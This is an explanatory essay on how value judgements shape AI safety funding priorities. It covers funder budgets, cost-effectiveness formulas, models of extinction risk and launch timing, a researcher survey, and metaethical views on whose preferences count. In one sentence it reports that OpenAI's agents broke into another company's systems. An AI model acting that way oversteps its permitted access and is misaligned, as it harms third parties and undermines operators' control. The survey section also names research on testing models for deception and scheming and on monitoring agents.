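# Value judgements in AI safety priorities: whose preferences count when cost-effectiveness analysis is not enough

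## How are AI safety priorities set, and what does cost-effectiveness analysis contribute?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Money and skilled people are limited, so someone has to decide which work comes first. Whoever decides has to judge what works, such as whether a training method will still hold when models grow more capable, or whether a treaty could survive a race between states. They also have to judge what matters, because lowering the odds of human extinction and protecting job applicants from a biased hiring system do different kinds of good.

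Cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how much good a unit of money or work does, using a measure of good that must be set before the analysis starts. It is a standard tool in effective altruism, a movement that tries to send donations where evidence suggests they will help most. Several large AI safety funders have ties to that movement.

### The work and the people who choose it

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while AI control researchers look for ways to limit the damage if a system does not. Evaluators test what models can do and how they behave, and governance specialists work on laws, standards and international agreements. Some projects aim to stop a company, a government or a small group from using AI to seize or entrench power. Others deal with harms from systems already in use, such as effects on children or workers. A few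 researchers study AI welfare, or whether AI systems could have interests of their own and what people would owe them if they did.

Philanthropists pay for much of this work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the grantmaking platform Manifund, includes the following estimates of their AI safety giving.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Staff seek out most grants themselves |
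| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Staff choose; no application route for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Advises major donors and runs its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Staff seek out most grants |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Pools money from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Part-time recommenders advise two funders |
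| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Part-time evaluators advise several funders |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Multi-donor fund with about one full-time employee |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Mainly calls for academic proposals |

These figures are best guesses, and some rows overlap because one funder gives through another. Several of the 2026 figures are uncertain. Longview's comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and Macroscopic's is an upper limit that also includes other causes, such as animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November.

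The figure for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has firmer support. According to its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, was $160 million. Coefficient accounts for over half of the 2026 money in Manifund's table, and most of its funds come from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, as does Jaan Tallinn, the former's original donor. The number of funders therefore overstates the number of separate sources of money.

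Two much larger sources of money have appeared. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, had interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but gave away only about $41 million that year. Its giving has since sped up, and by early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026). Those commitments span all its programmes. AI resilience, the programme closest to AI safety, is one of the three initial priorities it names.

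The other source is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which listed its shares in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity at $112 billion. Anthropic has also set aside 5 percent of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund, worth roughly $80 billion at the share price in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

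Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety, or when. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities for global health and animal welfare are seeking money from the same donors. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets from the two companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told him that spending a tenth of such assets each year would come to something like $40 billion. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* cautions that the real range is much wider than one figure suggests, because it depends on the share prices of two volatile companies. If even a twentieth of $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be more than all the funders in Manifund's digest together expect to give in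 2026.

Laboratories and governments also set priorities, and not always by calculating cost-effectiveness. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its models and internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the move to political pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems that summer. Britain's state-run AI Security Institute has a pooled fund for alignment research worth over £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

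Researchers also set priorities when they decide what to work on, and their time may be the tightest constraint. Coefficient says that its own growth is limited mainly by staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. Cost-effectiveness analysis can compare uses of a good researcher's time just as it compares uses of money.

### The three-factor formula

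Comparing two grants is easiest when both lead to the same outcome. Open Philanthropy once weighed a grant to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, against GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. It modelled the think tank's work as extra dollars reaching the global poor, the same benefit GiveDirectly provides, so it didn't have to decide whether one kind of benefit was better than another.

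Comparisons between whole problems rarely come out so neatly. For these, funders commonly look at a problem's importance, its tractability and its neglectedness, and the Longterm Wiki lists the same three criteria for Coefficient Giving. They fit together in one formula:

good per dollar = (good per share of problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase per dollar)

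Importance is the good done by solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one extra dollar represents, which is high when the problem has little funding. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar because the other units cancel, so the formula holds for any problem by arithmetic alone. It is useful because people can estimate each factor separately and see which ones they disagree about.

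Take an invented problem that receives $20 million a year. Suppose that solving 1 percent of it would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life, and that a 1 percent increase in resources would solve 0.05 percent of it. A 1 percent increase costs $200,000. That sum solves 0.05 percent of the problem and yields 500 healthy years, so each year costs $400. Written out in full:

10,000 × 0.05 × (1 ÷ 200,000) = 0.0025 healthy years per dollar

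If the same problem already received $200 million a year and nothing else differed, a 1 percent increase would cost $2 million, or $4,000 per healthy year.

That result holds only for the next dollar. Returns diminish as spending grows, because the best opportunities are funded first. One simple model keeps tractability fixed, so that every 1 percent increase in spending solves the same 0.05 percent of the problem, whatever the current budget. Progress then follows the logarithm of spending, and raising the budget from $20 million to R million solves a further 5 × ln(R/20) percent of the problem. Each doubling solves about 3.5 percent, but the first costs $20 million and the second costs $40 million. A further healthy year costs $400 at a budget of $20 million, $800 at $40 million and $1,600 at $80 million.

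The logarithmic model is a convenient simplification that is inaccurate at very high and very low budgets. Progress must eventually level off, because nobody can solve more than the whole of a problem. At very low budgets, returns may rise for a while, because half a research team can achieve much less than half of what a full team does.

Coefficient's growth shows why the choice of model matters. A 1 percent increase in its technical AI safety portfolio cost $1.7 million in 2024 and will cost over $10 million in 2026. If returns were logarithmic and nothing else had changed, an extra dollar would now do about a sixth of the good it did two years earlier. This calculation covers only Coefficient's portfolio, not the rest of the field. Coefficient argues that other things have changed, because transformative AI may arrive sooner than it used to expect. It also argues that money today is worth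 more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. If true, both claims could offset the loss. They are empirical claims, but the evidence to test them may not arrive before the money is spent.

### What evidence can estimate

Neglectedness is the easiest factor to measure because it requires little more than adding up budgets, but someone must still decide which budgets belong to the problem. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 differs from Coefficient's own figure of $351 million partly because the two cover different sets of grants. When Smith asked why Coefficient did not spend more on American democracy, Berger answered that the topic was "not as neglected" as others.

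Assessing tractability requires a forecast, which can draw on track records, pilot projects and expert judgement. For alignment research, all three provide little evidence because the systems that matter most do not exist yet. The assessment can also include an unnoticed choice about values, because it depends on how the problem is defined. A funder who defines the problem as human extinction may count a technique that keeps AI systems obedient as real progress. Someone worried about tyranny may see little progress, or even a setback, if the systems end up obeying only a few people.

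Importance is the factor that evidence alone cannot determine. It depends partly on facts, such as how likely a disaster is and how many people it would kill, and partly on a judgement about how much each outcome counts. In the invented problem, the figure of 10,000 healthy years already included that judgement, because it treats healthy years as what matters and counts everyone's years equally.

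GiveWell, a charity evaluator that uses cost-effectiveness estimates to compare global health programmes, has made its value judgements explicit. As Open Philanthropy described the method, GiveWell asked its staff how they would trade a rise in someone's income against an extra year of healthy life, and a year of healthy life against the death of a young child. It then combined the median answers to compare income with lives saved. The procedure is open and easy to repeat, but the median reflects the views of one group of employees. A different staff could rank charities differently using the same data on bed nets and cash transfers.

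Cost-effectiveness analysis is harder to apply to AI safety, because the outcomes range from lost jobs to the end of humanity. Berger's reasons for Coefficient's choices combine factual and moral claims. He defended the early bet on AI risk as "a low probability, but a really big outcome", which is mostly a factual claim but relies on an unstated view of how much the future counts. He made the moral premise explicit for farm animals, saying their treatment is a huge problem "to the extent that animals matter morally". Coefficient spreads its money across several worldviews, each combining values, factual assumptions and ways of weighing evidence, rather than basing all its giving on one answer to such questions.

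### Facts, values and tastes

Arguments about priorities often mix unknown facts, disputed values and donors' personal tastes. Suppose two donors disagree about whether to pay for a new method of detecting deception in AI models. If one expects the method to work on next year's models and the other does not, they disagree about a fact, and a good enough experiment would settle the question. If both expect it to work, but one would still rather spend the money on helping people whom AI systems are harming now, they rank the outcomes differently, so no experiment on the method would resolve their disagreement.

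Taste also differs from moral conviction. A donor who loves mathematics may prefer to fund theorem-proving because she enjoys it, and she need not think that people who fund something else are mistaken. A donor who puts present victims first usually does think so, or at least thinks that others have reason to listen, and he expects to have to defend his ranking. Donors rarely have to say whether they are acting on taste or moral conviction. Anthropic, for example, promised to match its employees' pledged gifts of shares to causes of their choice, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, and the match is the same whichever motive is behind the choice.

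Here, a non-objective value is a ranking of outcomes that informed people can dispute and no evidence can settle. The definition leaves open whether such a ranking can be true or false. It is also demanding, because many disagreements that look moral would shrink if both sides knew more. For example, a donor may care little about AI welfare only because she is sure that no AI system can feel anything, and she might care more if she came to doubt that.

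Some questions are hard to sort in this way. The Open Philanthropy researcher who described GiveWell's method put the probability that chimpanzees are conscious above 85 percent, but admitted to being unclear about what "consciousness" meant or what evidence would be relevant. More data on chimpanzees could change that estimate, but could not by itself settle what the word should cover or how much a chimpanzee's pain should count compared with a person's.

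## Where do value judgements enter the calculation, and how far do they change the result?

Anyone who estimates the cost-effectiveness of a grant makes value judgements, many of which look like technical settings. For example, a spreadsheet may have a cell for the number of years to model, and whoever enters 100 has decided to leave out everyone who lives after that. The table below lists the main decisions, with two possible answers to each.

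| Decision | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes count | Deaths and extinction only | Lost freedom, unfairness and suffering as well |
| Whose welfare counts | Humans | Humans, animals and perhaps AI systems |
| How much future people count | Not at all | As much as people alive now |
| How much a benefit loses by coming later | Nothing | A fixed percentage for each year of delay |
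| How to treat risk | Aim for the best average result | Put extra weight on avoiding the worst result |
| How much evidence is enough | A plausible argument | Measured results |
| What would count as solving the problem | AI systems obey their operators | AI systems obey, and no small group controls them |

When analysts change one value judgement and keep the rest of the calculation fixed, the ranking of projects sometimes hardly changes and sometimes reverses.

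### Which outcomes and whose welfare

Malaria nets and work on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) both save lives, so an analyst who counts only human lives can easily compare them. To include hens, the analyst also needs a number for how much a hen's suffering counts relative to a person's.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, has made both comparisons. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes an analysis by Clatterbuck's colleague Laura Duffy, who considered only the next three generations and assumed that population and quality of life would stay roughly the same. Duffy measured each project by how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk it removed per billion dollars. Researchers in the field usually estimate that an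 effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars.

Projects that removed less than about 1.5 basis points of existential risk per billion dollars did roughly as well as malaria nets, and those that removed far more did 10 to 50 times better. Even under the most favourable assumptions, some of them implausible, existential-risk work was only about a hundred times better than nets. When human lives were the sole measure, the ranking therefore depended on a factual question, how much risk a billion dollars removes.

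Including hens' welfare changed the ranking. Under Rethink Priorities' estimates of how intense a hen's pleasures and pains can be, campaigns to free hens from cages did at least as well as existential-risk work in every plausible scenario. Even if someone thinks those estimates are too high and lowers them, only a couple of the existential-risk scenarios come out much better than the campaigns. A funder who wants to include AI welfare needs a similar estimate for AI systems, but has much less to base it on.

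### People who do not exist yet

It is easy to assume that large spending to prevent extinction makes sense only to someone who cares about the distant future. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tested that assumption by leaving future generations out. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. They care only about their own lives, and the best division satisfies this equation:

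share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = responsiveness of the risk × size of the risk × value of remaining life

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is measured in years of average consumption. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years' worth. If the risk is 1 percent and responsiveness is only 0.01, multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. People who care only about themselves should then spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk.

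Jones's main estimate is deliberately cautious. It assumes that the risk is 1 percent over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. When he added concern for one future generation, as large as the present one, the figure rose to 29.5 percent.

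Giving weight to future people nearly doubled the best level of spending, but the case for spending did not depend on it. Changing the factual assumptions had effects at least as large. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level fell from 15.8 to 5.9 percent. Halving the value of a life, which is partly a value judgement itself, lowered it from 15.8 to 8.3 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP when the calculation left out future people and 18.4 percent when it included one future generation. Spending nothing was best in 33.1 percent of the first set of runs and 15.0 percent of the second, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much risk a given sum would remove, so these averages depend heavily on the ranges Jones chose.

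Even so, a donor who accepts Jones's assumptions can favour a large increase in AI safety spending without settling how much future people matter. In about two-thirds of his selfish simulations, the best level of spending was at least 1 percent of GDP. For the United States, 1 percent is roughly $290 billion a year, more than 150 times what the funders in Manifund's digest expect to give in 2026.

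The weight given to future people matters far more when a model looks beyond a generation or two. Arvo Muñoz Morán estimated the value of avoiding extinction under different assumptions about future growth and risk. If the present is unusually dangerous and the value in each later period grows with the cube of time, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it would be with constant risk and no growth. If the risk stays high forever, preventing one catastrophe adds little value because another will probably follow.

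These are forecasts about growth and danger, but whether they matter to a decision depends on the funder's values. A funder who cares about only three generations can ignore nearly all of that range, but it can outweigh every other number in the calculation for a funder who counts everyone equally.

### Survival or a better future

People who do give great weight to the future still have to decide what they want from it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, approximates the value of the long-run future with two factors:

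value = surviving × flourishing

Surviving is the probability of getting through this century without losing nearly everything of value. Flourishing is how good the future would be on average if we did, as a fraction of the best feasible future. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* uses illustrative values of 0.8 for surviving and 0.1 for flourishing, which multiply to give an expected value of 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise the expected value to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, with the same risk to survival, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising flourishing from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

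The ratio is very sensitive to the two inputs. The table includes estimates from Forethought's *Supplement* and, for comparison, a last row calculated with the same formula.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Loss from poor flourishing ÷ loss from non-survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Estimating the chance of survival is mainly forecasting, but it also requires a judgement about what counts as losing nearly everything. Forethought sets the line at 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, a pleasant world confined to Earth for ever might fall below that line and count as a failure to survive.

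Estimating flourishing requires a view on what makes a future good. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous world is nearly as good as a future can be might put it at 0.9, as in the last row, which would make survival the bigger problem. Someone who thinks the best futures require vast resources, all used in exactly the right way, will choose a much lower number. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, accept that if survival would very probably lead to a near-best future, there is more to gain from ensuring survival.

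A commenter on *Should We Aim for Flourishing Over Mere Survival?*, a LessWrong discussion, objects on factual grounds that solving alignment would probably bring a near-best future, while failing to solve it would kill everyone. If so, work that made survival more likely would also make flourishing more likely, and a funder would have little reason to choose between them.

Scale is also only one of the three factors in the cost-effectiveness formula, alongside neglectedness and tractability. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel out. Its best guess is that flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale, which would make work on it much more cost-effective. Forethought nevertheless recommends significant work on both, and says that if its argument fails,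 it probably fails on tractability.

### Time and risk for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if only the interests of people alive today count. Launching it might kill everyone, but it might also lead to cures for ageing and most diseases.

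In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if the launch goes well. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

The result depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom says his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk and possible future people count. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

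Besides launching now or never, there is the option of waiting. Safety research can lower the risk in the meantime, but people keep dying of other causes. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, and safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, people alive today would gain the most years of life by waiting about eight months.

That calculation treats a year of life as equally valuable whenever it comes. If people instead value it 3 percent less for every year they have to wait, the best delay grows to more than two and a half years. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the same discount rate lengthens the best delay from about nine years to eleven. But if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the delay, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

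Views on fairness also affect the preferred launch date. Giving priority to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who believes that life after about seventy adds little would prefer a later launch, to protect the young. Bostrom rejects that belief, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age largely because of illness and loneliness.

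He says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI development and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Attitudes to risk can change the answer just as much. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers how much risk people should accept from an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone at the outset. If each doubling of income improves their lives by the same amount, they should accept a 33 percent risk. On the more common assumption that each doubling helps less than the one before, they should accept 2 percent or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even quite cautious people should accept about 25 percent, because they would then be weighing one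 risk of death against another.

Caution can also take different forms, and Rethink Priorities modelled three of them. According to Clatterbuck, people who mainly want to avoid the worst outcome tend to favour existential-risk work even more strongly than people who maximise the average result. People who hate the thought of their money achieving nothing tend to prefer global health, as do people who dislike betting on unknown probabilities. Extinction may not be the worst outcome, so a very cautious funder who fears a long and miserable AI dictatorship more than extinction could give preventing extinction a lower priority.

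### How much evidence is enough

Evidence rarely proves a claim, so someone has to decide when it is strong enough to act on. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. It should take stronger evidence to declare a drug free of poison than to declare a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

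Suppose two funders agree on the evidence from tests, which gives a new deception detector an 80 percent chance of working on next year's models. One thinks that relying on a faulty detector would be nine times as bad as relying on a working one would be good. She needs to be at least 90 percent sure that it works, so she pays for more tests. The other thinks that the harm and the benefit are equal in size. He needs to be only 50 percent sure, so he pays to put the detector into use.

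Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that researchers can avoid this problem by reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others. That would help the two funders, who could each apply their own threshold to the same 80 percent. But researchers also have to make judgements before they have a probability to report.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas describes pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the toxic chemical dioxin, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks harm to the public. An AI evaluator marking a model's ambiguous answer as honest or deceptive faces a similar choice, and a reported failure rate will reflect many such choices.

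The problem is worse when the probabilities are tiny. Clatterbuck says working on these models made her more wary of estimates that depend on one-in-a-million chances. If the true chance is one in a billion, the expected benefit is a thousand times smaller, and it may be impossible to tell which chance is right. Funders may reasonably differ on whether to set such a project aside, give it a small grant or pay for research to narrow the uncertainty.

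### What would count as progress

A survey of AI safety researchers shows how much an estimate of tractability depends on the definition of progress. For *Expert Survey* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research areas. The 53 who responded rated only the areas they knew well.

For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement for importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement for tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two average scores. The table shows the four highest-ranked areas and two others,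 with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
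| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
| Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

With so few ratings, the exact order means little. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, the area would have dropped to third place. The pattern across areas is more informative. Tests and monitoring did well, and theoretical work on machine learning did badly.

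O'Brien and colleagues defined tractability as the progress $10 million could produce in two years, which also affected the order. Controlling access scored as high on importance as testing for deception, but low on tractability. If a larger budget or a longer deadline had raised its tractability score to 4.25, the two would have tied. They acknowledge that this definition puts slower and more expensive work at a disadvantage, and they list such areas separately for funders with more money or patience.

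Under the survey's definition of importance, an area could earn a 5 by preventing extinction or by preventing accidents that kill a few hundred people, because both pass the threshold. Lost freedom and the suffering of AI systems do not count unless people also die or the economy is harmed. The survey also left out governance and research on AI's social effects, so a funder cannot use its ratings to choose between a technical project and a treaty.

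Some of the researchers saw a conflict of values in monitoring AI agents. They supported more funding for it but warned that the same tools could be used for surveillance, and they wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control. A funder who fears tyranny would also want to know who runs a monitoring system before counting it as progress.

### The panel example

To see how values affect the result once the factual estimates are settled, suppose a panel has $6 million to spend on four projects. Its members hold three value systems, based on long-run survival, the people alive now, and reducing suffering in any being that can suffer. The panel gives these weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively.

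All the members accept the following scores, which state how much good each project does per million dollars according to each value system.

| Project | Long-run survival (weight 0.5) | People alive now (weight 0.3) | Suffering in any being (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits of deployed systems | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| AI-welfare research | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Safety standards | 7 | 7 | 7 |

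The example unrealistically assumes constant returns, so the sixth million does as much good as the first. A member who follows only one value system therefore has no reason to split the money. One who cares about long-run survival would put all $6 million into alignment research, one who cares about people alive now would put it into audits, and one who cares about suffering would put it into AI-welfare research. Each would score 60 points on their own scale.

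New evidence could change some of these choices. If a study showed that alignment research did only 6 points of good per million dollars for long-run survival, members who care most about survival would switch to safety standards. They would still not pay for audits, which score 1 on their scale.

Safety standards come second under every value system. Spending the whole budget on them would score 42 on each scale, which is 18 points lower than alignment research for long-run survival, 18 higher for people alive now and 24 higher for reducing suffering. Each column has its own scale, so the panel cannot yet say whether the 18 points lost on survival are worth more or less than the points gained on the others.

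## Are these values only subjective, and what follows if they are?

Suppose two members of the panel, Ruth and Daniel, accept all the scores and still disagree. Ruth thinks preventing human extinction matters more than preventing the harm AI systems do to people now, and Daniel thinks the opposite. No further study of alignment or audits would settle their dispute. Whether one of them could still be mistaken depends on what moral judgements are, which is the subject of metaethics.

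### Four accounts of the dispute

Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If this dispute has an objective answer, at least one of the two is wrong. But realists need not think that every dispute has one. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, the philosopher David Enoch defends a strong form of realism but claims only that some moral truths are perfectly objective. A realist could therefore be certain that torturing people for fun is objectively wrong, yet doubt that there is an objective rate for trading extinction risk against present harm.

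Subjectivists think the truth of a moral judgement depends on the attitudes of the person making it. In the simplest version, Ruth's claim is true for her because she cares more about preventing extinction, and Daniel's is true for him because he cares more about present harm. People can still know truths that depend on attitudes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, a diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone believes, but it is worth $1,000 only because people value it that highly. A jeweller can know its price or get it wrong.

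Expressivists think Ruth and Daniel are expressing attitudes rather than describing anything, even those attitudes. A. J. Ayer compared calling theft wrong to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. On this account, Ruth is voicing support for preventing extinction first, and she and Daniel disagree the way two people do when they want to drive the same car to different places. That would explain why moral disputes are often heated and hard to end.

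Expressivists have trouble explaining moral claims inside longer sentences, though. Ruth can say "if preventing extinction matters more, we should fund alignment research first" without voicing support for anything, so expressivists have to explain what the "if" clause means. Simon Blackburn has tried to show that expressivists can still speak of moral truth and valid moral arguments. His critics ask how his view would then differ from realism.

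Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what rational people would agree to under specified conditions. In John Rawls's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* summarises, the principles of justice are those that free and equal citizens would choose without knowing who they are or what they deeply care about. For Ruth and Daniel, much would depend on who takes part in the choice. People who knew they were alive today would compare their chance of dying in a catastrophe with, say, their chance of losing a job to a biased hiring system. If they might belong to any later generation, extinction would probably weigh more. But someone would first have to decide whether to include people who will never be born if humanity dies out.

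Constructivists also disagree about how much agreement reason can produce (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*, 2011). Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must, to be coherent, value humanity in everyone. Sharon Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on the values she starts with. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who aimed to maximize human suffering would have reason to torture people. On Street's account, Ruth and Daniel could each be right from their own standpoint.

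Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, agree with realists that moral claims aim at objective truth but think that nothing in the world makes them true. On this view, Ruth and Daniel are both wrong. Philosophers have not settled which of these accounts is correct, so it matters how much a funder's decision depends on the answer.

### What people would want if they knew more

Few subjectivists think a person's present preferences determine what is good for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible. Marrying him would not benefit her. Many subjectivists therefore appeal to idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if she had full information and had reflected on it.

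If people's values depend on their idealised preferences, funders can be wrong about what they value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a woman who feels passionately about a cause but would reject those feelings if she knew that they came from wanting to impress a friend. A subjectivist can say that she does not really value the cause.

Carlsmith objects that different routes of reflection may lead to different conclusions. Suppose Daniel reads interviews with people harmed by automated decisions and then a history of nuclear near-misses. Reading them in the opposite order might leave him with different priorities, even though he would know the same facts. If so, there may be no single answer to what he would want with full information.

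Choosing a method of reflection is just as hard. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her has to decide whether reading it would be part of reflecting well or a kind of brainwashing. She would call the change insight afterwards, but a victim of brainwashing might say the same. She could rely on the method she trusts now, but she may be torn between several or trust a bad one. If she asks instead which method her ideal self would choose, she first has to know what makes a self ideal.

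Enoch has asked why subjectivists should idealise at all, and returned to the problem in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel. People check a watch's batteries because the watch can be wrong about the time. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would not have that reason to check. Likewise, if people's responses make things valuable, it is unclear why informed responses should count for more than uninformed ones. A subjectivist can answer that information helps people get what they already want, as when it stops someone drinking petrol that she has mistaken for gin. That answer works for factual mistakes, but it does not settle what a person should do when her deepest aims conflict.

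Different people could end up even further apart. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers two people who both become classical utilitarians, wanting as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. If no objective fact settles those questions, correcting factual errors and inconsistencies may not bring the two together. People's present agreement may also be a poor guide to whether they would agree after more reflection, because they have reflected very little so far. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after 10 metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

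In reply, idealisers can hope that most careful methods of idealising lead to roughly the same values, although nobody can currently check this. They can also idealise in small steps, starting with obvious improvements such as more time and better information, and let the slightly wiser person choose the next step. This would probably help at first, but that person would eventually face the same hard choices between methods.

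A more modest reply is that reflection can be useful without giving a complete ranking. Suppose someone offered the panel a fifth project that scored 5 under all three value systems. Safety standards score 7 under all three, so they would be the better choice whichever system Daniel accepted after reflection. His uncertainty about which he would accept matters only for comparisons on which the systems disagree.

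Some idealisers argue that trusting reflection is a safe bet. If different ways of reflecting lead to the same values, people who ignore reflection miss something important, and if those ways lead to different values, no result is better than any other. That may persuade someone with few settled values, but Daniel could lose a conviction he thinks worth defending. Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their imagined wiser selves as advisers but must still choose which to follow.

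### Is it pointless to argue?

People sometimes draw practical conclusions from the claim that values are not objective. Each of the three conclusions below needs a second premise, which people often leave unstated.

| Conclusion | Premise it also needs |
|---|---|
| Arguing about values is pointless | Argument is useful only when there is an objective answer to find |
| All preferences count equally | If no preference is objectively better, each should get the same weight |
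| Whoever owns the money may decide | If no ranking is objectively right, the owner's ranking should settle the matter |

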